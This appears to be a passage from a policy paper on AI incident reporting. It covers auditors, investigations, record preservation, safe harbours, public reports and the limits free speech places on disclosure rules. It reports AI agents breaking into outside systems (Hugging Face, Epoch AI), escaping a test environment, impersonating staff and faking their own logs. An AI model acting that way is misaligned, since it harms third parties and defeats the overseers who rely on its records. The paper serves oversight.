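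California's laws regulate auditors but do not appear to make any frontier developer hire one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that set minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed. Newsom then asked his experts whether California should require auditors inside frontier laboratories and outside verification of safety filings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they recommended independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

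Some developers have offered to go further than the law requires. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the laboratory. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. A near miss is much harder to hide from an embedded evaluator, who may hear about a failed test the same week, than from an auditor who visits once a year and mostly sees records that the firm has kept and organised.

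How much an outside evaluation can reveal depends on its terms, which the firm sets under a voluntary pledge. The firm can choose the evaluator, decide which systems the evaluator may see and end the arrangement. METR and Redwood Research did useful work on the Hugging Face break-in but had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. Even an auditor who resists that pressure needs the firm's help because, as Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, developers control much of the data and computing power that testing requires.

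An experiment with polluting factories suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors falsely cleared far fewer plants, and the plants then cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI audits, which rely much more on judgement than smokestack readings do.

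California's November proposals contain much of this design. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning the evaluations itself. Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

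There may not be enough independent experts for either approach. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead Newsom's 2025 working group, moved to Anthropic. Michael Chen joined Cal OES, two others went to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show how small the field is. Rules on how soon auditors may join a firm they have audited would help, but they would also make auditors even harder to recruit.

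AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that embedded evaluators and audits do not address the engineering failures behind the break-in. Whether that is true depends on what an auditor may examine. An auditor with access to OpenAI's test environment could have asked why agents were able to reach the internet.

### Investigations and records

First reports are usually incomplete. Eight days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Reuters reported that they had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal. Branch (2026) complains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what officials and outside researchers learn. A compulsory investigation would give part of that decision to someone else.

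The United States investigates aviation accidents through a separate board that can demand evidence but does not punish anyone. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims may use the underlying facts. GovAI recommends independent investigations for AI incidents and near misses that are serious enough. California's November proposals would have Cal OES investigate whenever the state orders a developer to shut down a model. That condition is too narrow to cover a case like Hugging Face, where the attack was over before officials could have ordered anything.

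Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose evidence. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. But a lawsuit is meant to establish liability, may take years, and could end in a settlement from which other developers learn nothing.

Compulsory investigations make reporting more burdensome. If a short report brings investigators on site for months, a developer has another reason to decide that nothing reportable happened. An agency could reduce this problem by also investigating credible tips from outsiders, so that staying silent would not reliably avoid an inquiry. It could also reserve full investigations for the few cases likely to teach other developers something.

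Investigators need records, and Wei and Heim warned that firms worried about lawsuits may keep fewer of them. In July, Anthropic was able to find a break-in from April because it still had the test transcripts. A preservation rule would make keeping such records normal practice. One proposal, SAFE, lists nine kinds of evidence that a firm must preserve after a reportable event, including prompts, the tools an agent used, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, a company newsletter, says more than 120 organisations back the proposal. It also warns that such a list can cause institutions to miss incidents whose evidence it leaves out.

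If a firm starts preserving records only after an incident, it may already have deleted what investigators need. Keeping every conversation with every customer would be expensive and bad for privacy. It would be better to keep full records of high-risk tests and internal use for a fixed period, and to stop deleting anything relevant once an incident comes to light. Developers should store these records where their agents cannot reach them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs.

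Making agents traceable to their developers would help victims such as Hugging Face do some of the checking. If agents carried an identifier that only their developer could issue, a victim could report it to the agency, as a witness might report a number plate. An escaped agent might remove its identifier, but the agency could still ask developers to compare the victim's records of times and network addresses with their own, if they had kept any.

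### Safe harbours

Hoefer notes that a candid report can help plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as it helps other developers. In Buie-Moltz (2026), *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they expect a report to trigger punishment or a shutdown automatically.

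A safe harbour can protect a firm in several ways. It can

- stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence,
- reduce or waive the fine for a violation that the firm reports promptly, or
- shield the firm from liability for the harm itself.

Critics object that safe harbours excuse negligence, which is a strong argument against shielding a firm from liability for harm. Suppose a developer switches off a safeguard to save money, and its agent then wipes a company's payroll records. If a prompt report cancelled the developer's liability, the company would bear the loss from the developer's decision, and the developer would have less reason to keep the safeguard on next time. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers three approaches to harm from AI agents: ordinary lawsuits, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosures, and no-fault funds, which compensate victims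 without deciding who was to blame. A fund could compensate the victim even if immunity blocked a lawsuit, but somebody would have to finance it.

Rep. Moran's bill would keep the report itself out of court, which does not create the same problem. The payroll company could still ask a court for the developer's logs and engineers' testimony, and would lose only the use of the report as evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to remain liable for severe harm, with no "blanket safe harbor", which leaves room for narrow protection of reports.

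The protection should come with conditions, as aviation's immunity does. An AI version could exclude firms that delay reporting, omit known facts or repeat a failure they promised to fix. GovAI's call to pilot such arrangements is sensible, because nobody yet has good evidence of how AI developers would respond to them.

Kolt and colleagues suggest a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. A developer would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. If a $50 million deposit were returned over five years, a firm that hid an incident in the first year could lose most of the deposit without a court case. Somebody would still have to discover the incident and decide that the firm had acted in bad faith, and a developer that expected to hide things might not join.

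### Reports from victims and the public

American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state agencies, because no single group sees all the harm. Wei and Heim think AI may need similarly broad coverage. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto. In it, AI models that anyone can download powered a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and adapted its strategy as it spread. Reports of such cases would have to come mainly from victims and independent researchers, because the models' developers may have no logs.

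An incident in October suggests that an outsider can encourage candour. Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research group, while looking for answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they found their way back to the real one twice. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. He concedes that both also had reputational reasons to be open, so the case is suggestive at best. It also involved a victim able to notice and explain the attack.

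Public reports will include mistakes, duplicates and complaints from competitors. An agency can manage this by asking for evidence, such as a log or transcript, and prioritizing reports that several people make separately. Cal OES already has a portal for the public but does not have to review the reports it receives. If it had to review those with technical evidence and ask the developer for an explanation, staying silent would be riskier for developers whenever their models had interacted with someone else's system.

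Researchers who look for problems also need protection. Newsom's 2025 working group found that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, and it called for a safe harbour for those researchers, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Unlike a safe harbour for developers, this would make problems more likely to be discovered. Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the protection would need rules on what researchers may test and how quickly they must tell the developer the results.

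### Limits on publicity

Publishing more reports would let outsiders check them, but some details should stay secret for a while. OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about. If OpenAI had published the details before the flaw was fixed, criminals could have used it against anyone with the same software. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days. Governments could treat incident reports similarly, with a short public notice at first and a fuller account later.

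Trade secrets are harder to deal with because a software update doesn't remove the need to protect them. An agency could publish the date of an incident, the kind of failure, the harm and the developer's remedy without revealing how the developer trained the model. Firms will sometimes claim that even these details are secret. An agency with the full report can judge that claim, which is a good reason to separate what a firm must report from what the agency publishes.

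The US Constitution's protection of free speech may also limit what a state can make companies say. In 2022 California passed a law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content, and the state would publish the reports. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. The trial judge refused to block the law, applying a lenient test for laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell.

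In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states disagreed. It held that the reports forced companies to express views on controversial categories of speech and went beyond ordinary commercial information. The state therefore had to pass the strictest constitutional test, and it probably could not. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

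A duty to report AI incidents is much easier to defend. The date of a break-in, the systems an agent entered and the steps a developer took are facts, and companies have long had to report workplace injuries and dangerous products. A developer could more plausibly object to explaining why an incident shows increased catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about such risks. A law can avoid part of this problem by defining incidents as observable events, such as a model entering an outside system without permission. This would also make it harder for firms to argue that an incident does not count.

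Risk assessments are more open to legal challenge. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court upheld an injunction against a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The state stressed that the reports were confidential, but the court still applied free-speech law. A developer could challenge SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use on the same grounds. California could reply that these summaries concern what a product can physically do, such as help make a weapon, and not which opinions children should read. That is a good reply, but courts have not settled how widely it applies.

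### Which remedies should come first?

The table ranks the remedies by how much they would probably change a firm's decision to report. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has compared these remedies in the AI industry.

| Rank | Remedy | Effect on the chance of discovery | Effect on the cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wider triggers | Little directly, but silence about a near miss becomes an offence | More events to report |
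| 2 | Auditors whom the state assigns, with full access | Large, including for events inside the laboratory | Small if findings stay confidential |
| 3 | Protection for all staff and contractors | Potentially large | Little change |
| 4 | Record-keeping and traceable agents | Moderate; helps auditors, insiders and victims prove what happened | Some cost for storage |
| 5 | Channels for victims and researchers | Large when a model reaches outsiders, otherwise small | Little change |
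| 6 | Narrow safe harbours | Little direct change | Lower legal cost |
| 7 | Compulsory investigations | Moderate; exposes what a report left out | Higher |

Safe harbours rank low because they can work only when a firm sees a real chance of discovery. If a firm is sure that nobody will find out, even a cheap report costs more than silence. With the invented figures used earlier, a firm that sees a 15% chance of discovery would stay silent if reporting cost $20 million but would report if a safe harbour cut the cost to $10 million.

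Investigations rank last as a way to get firms to report, but they may do more than any other remedy to prevent future incidents, because a short report rarely explains why a safeguard failed.

Cost and timing could justify a different sequence. Extending whistleblower protection requires a few changes to SB 53's definitions and hardly any new staff, while state-approved auditors will take longer. Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verifiers and until 1 December to complete key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.
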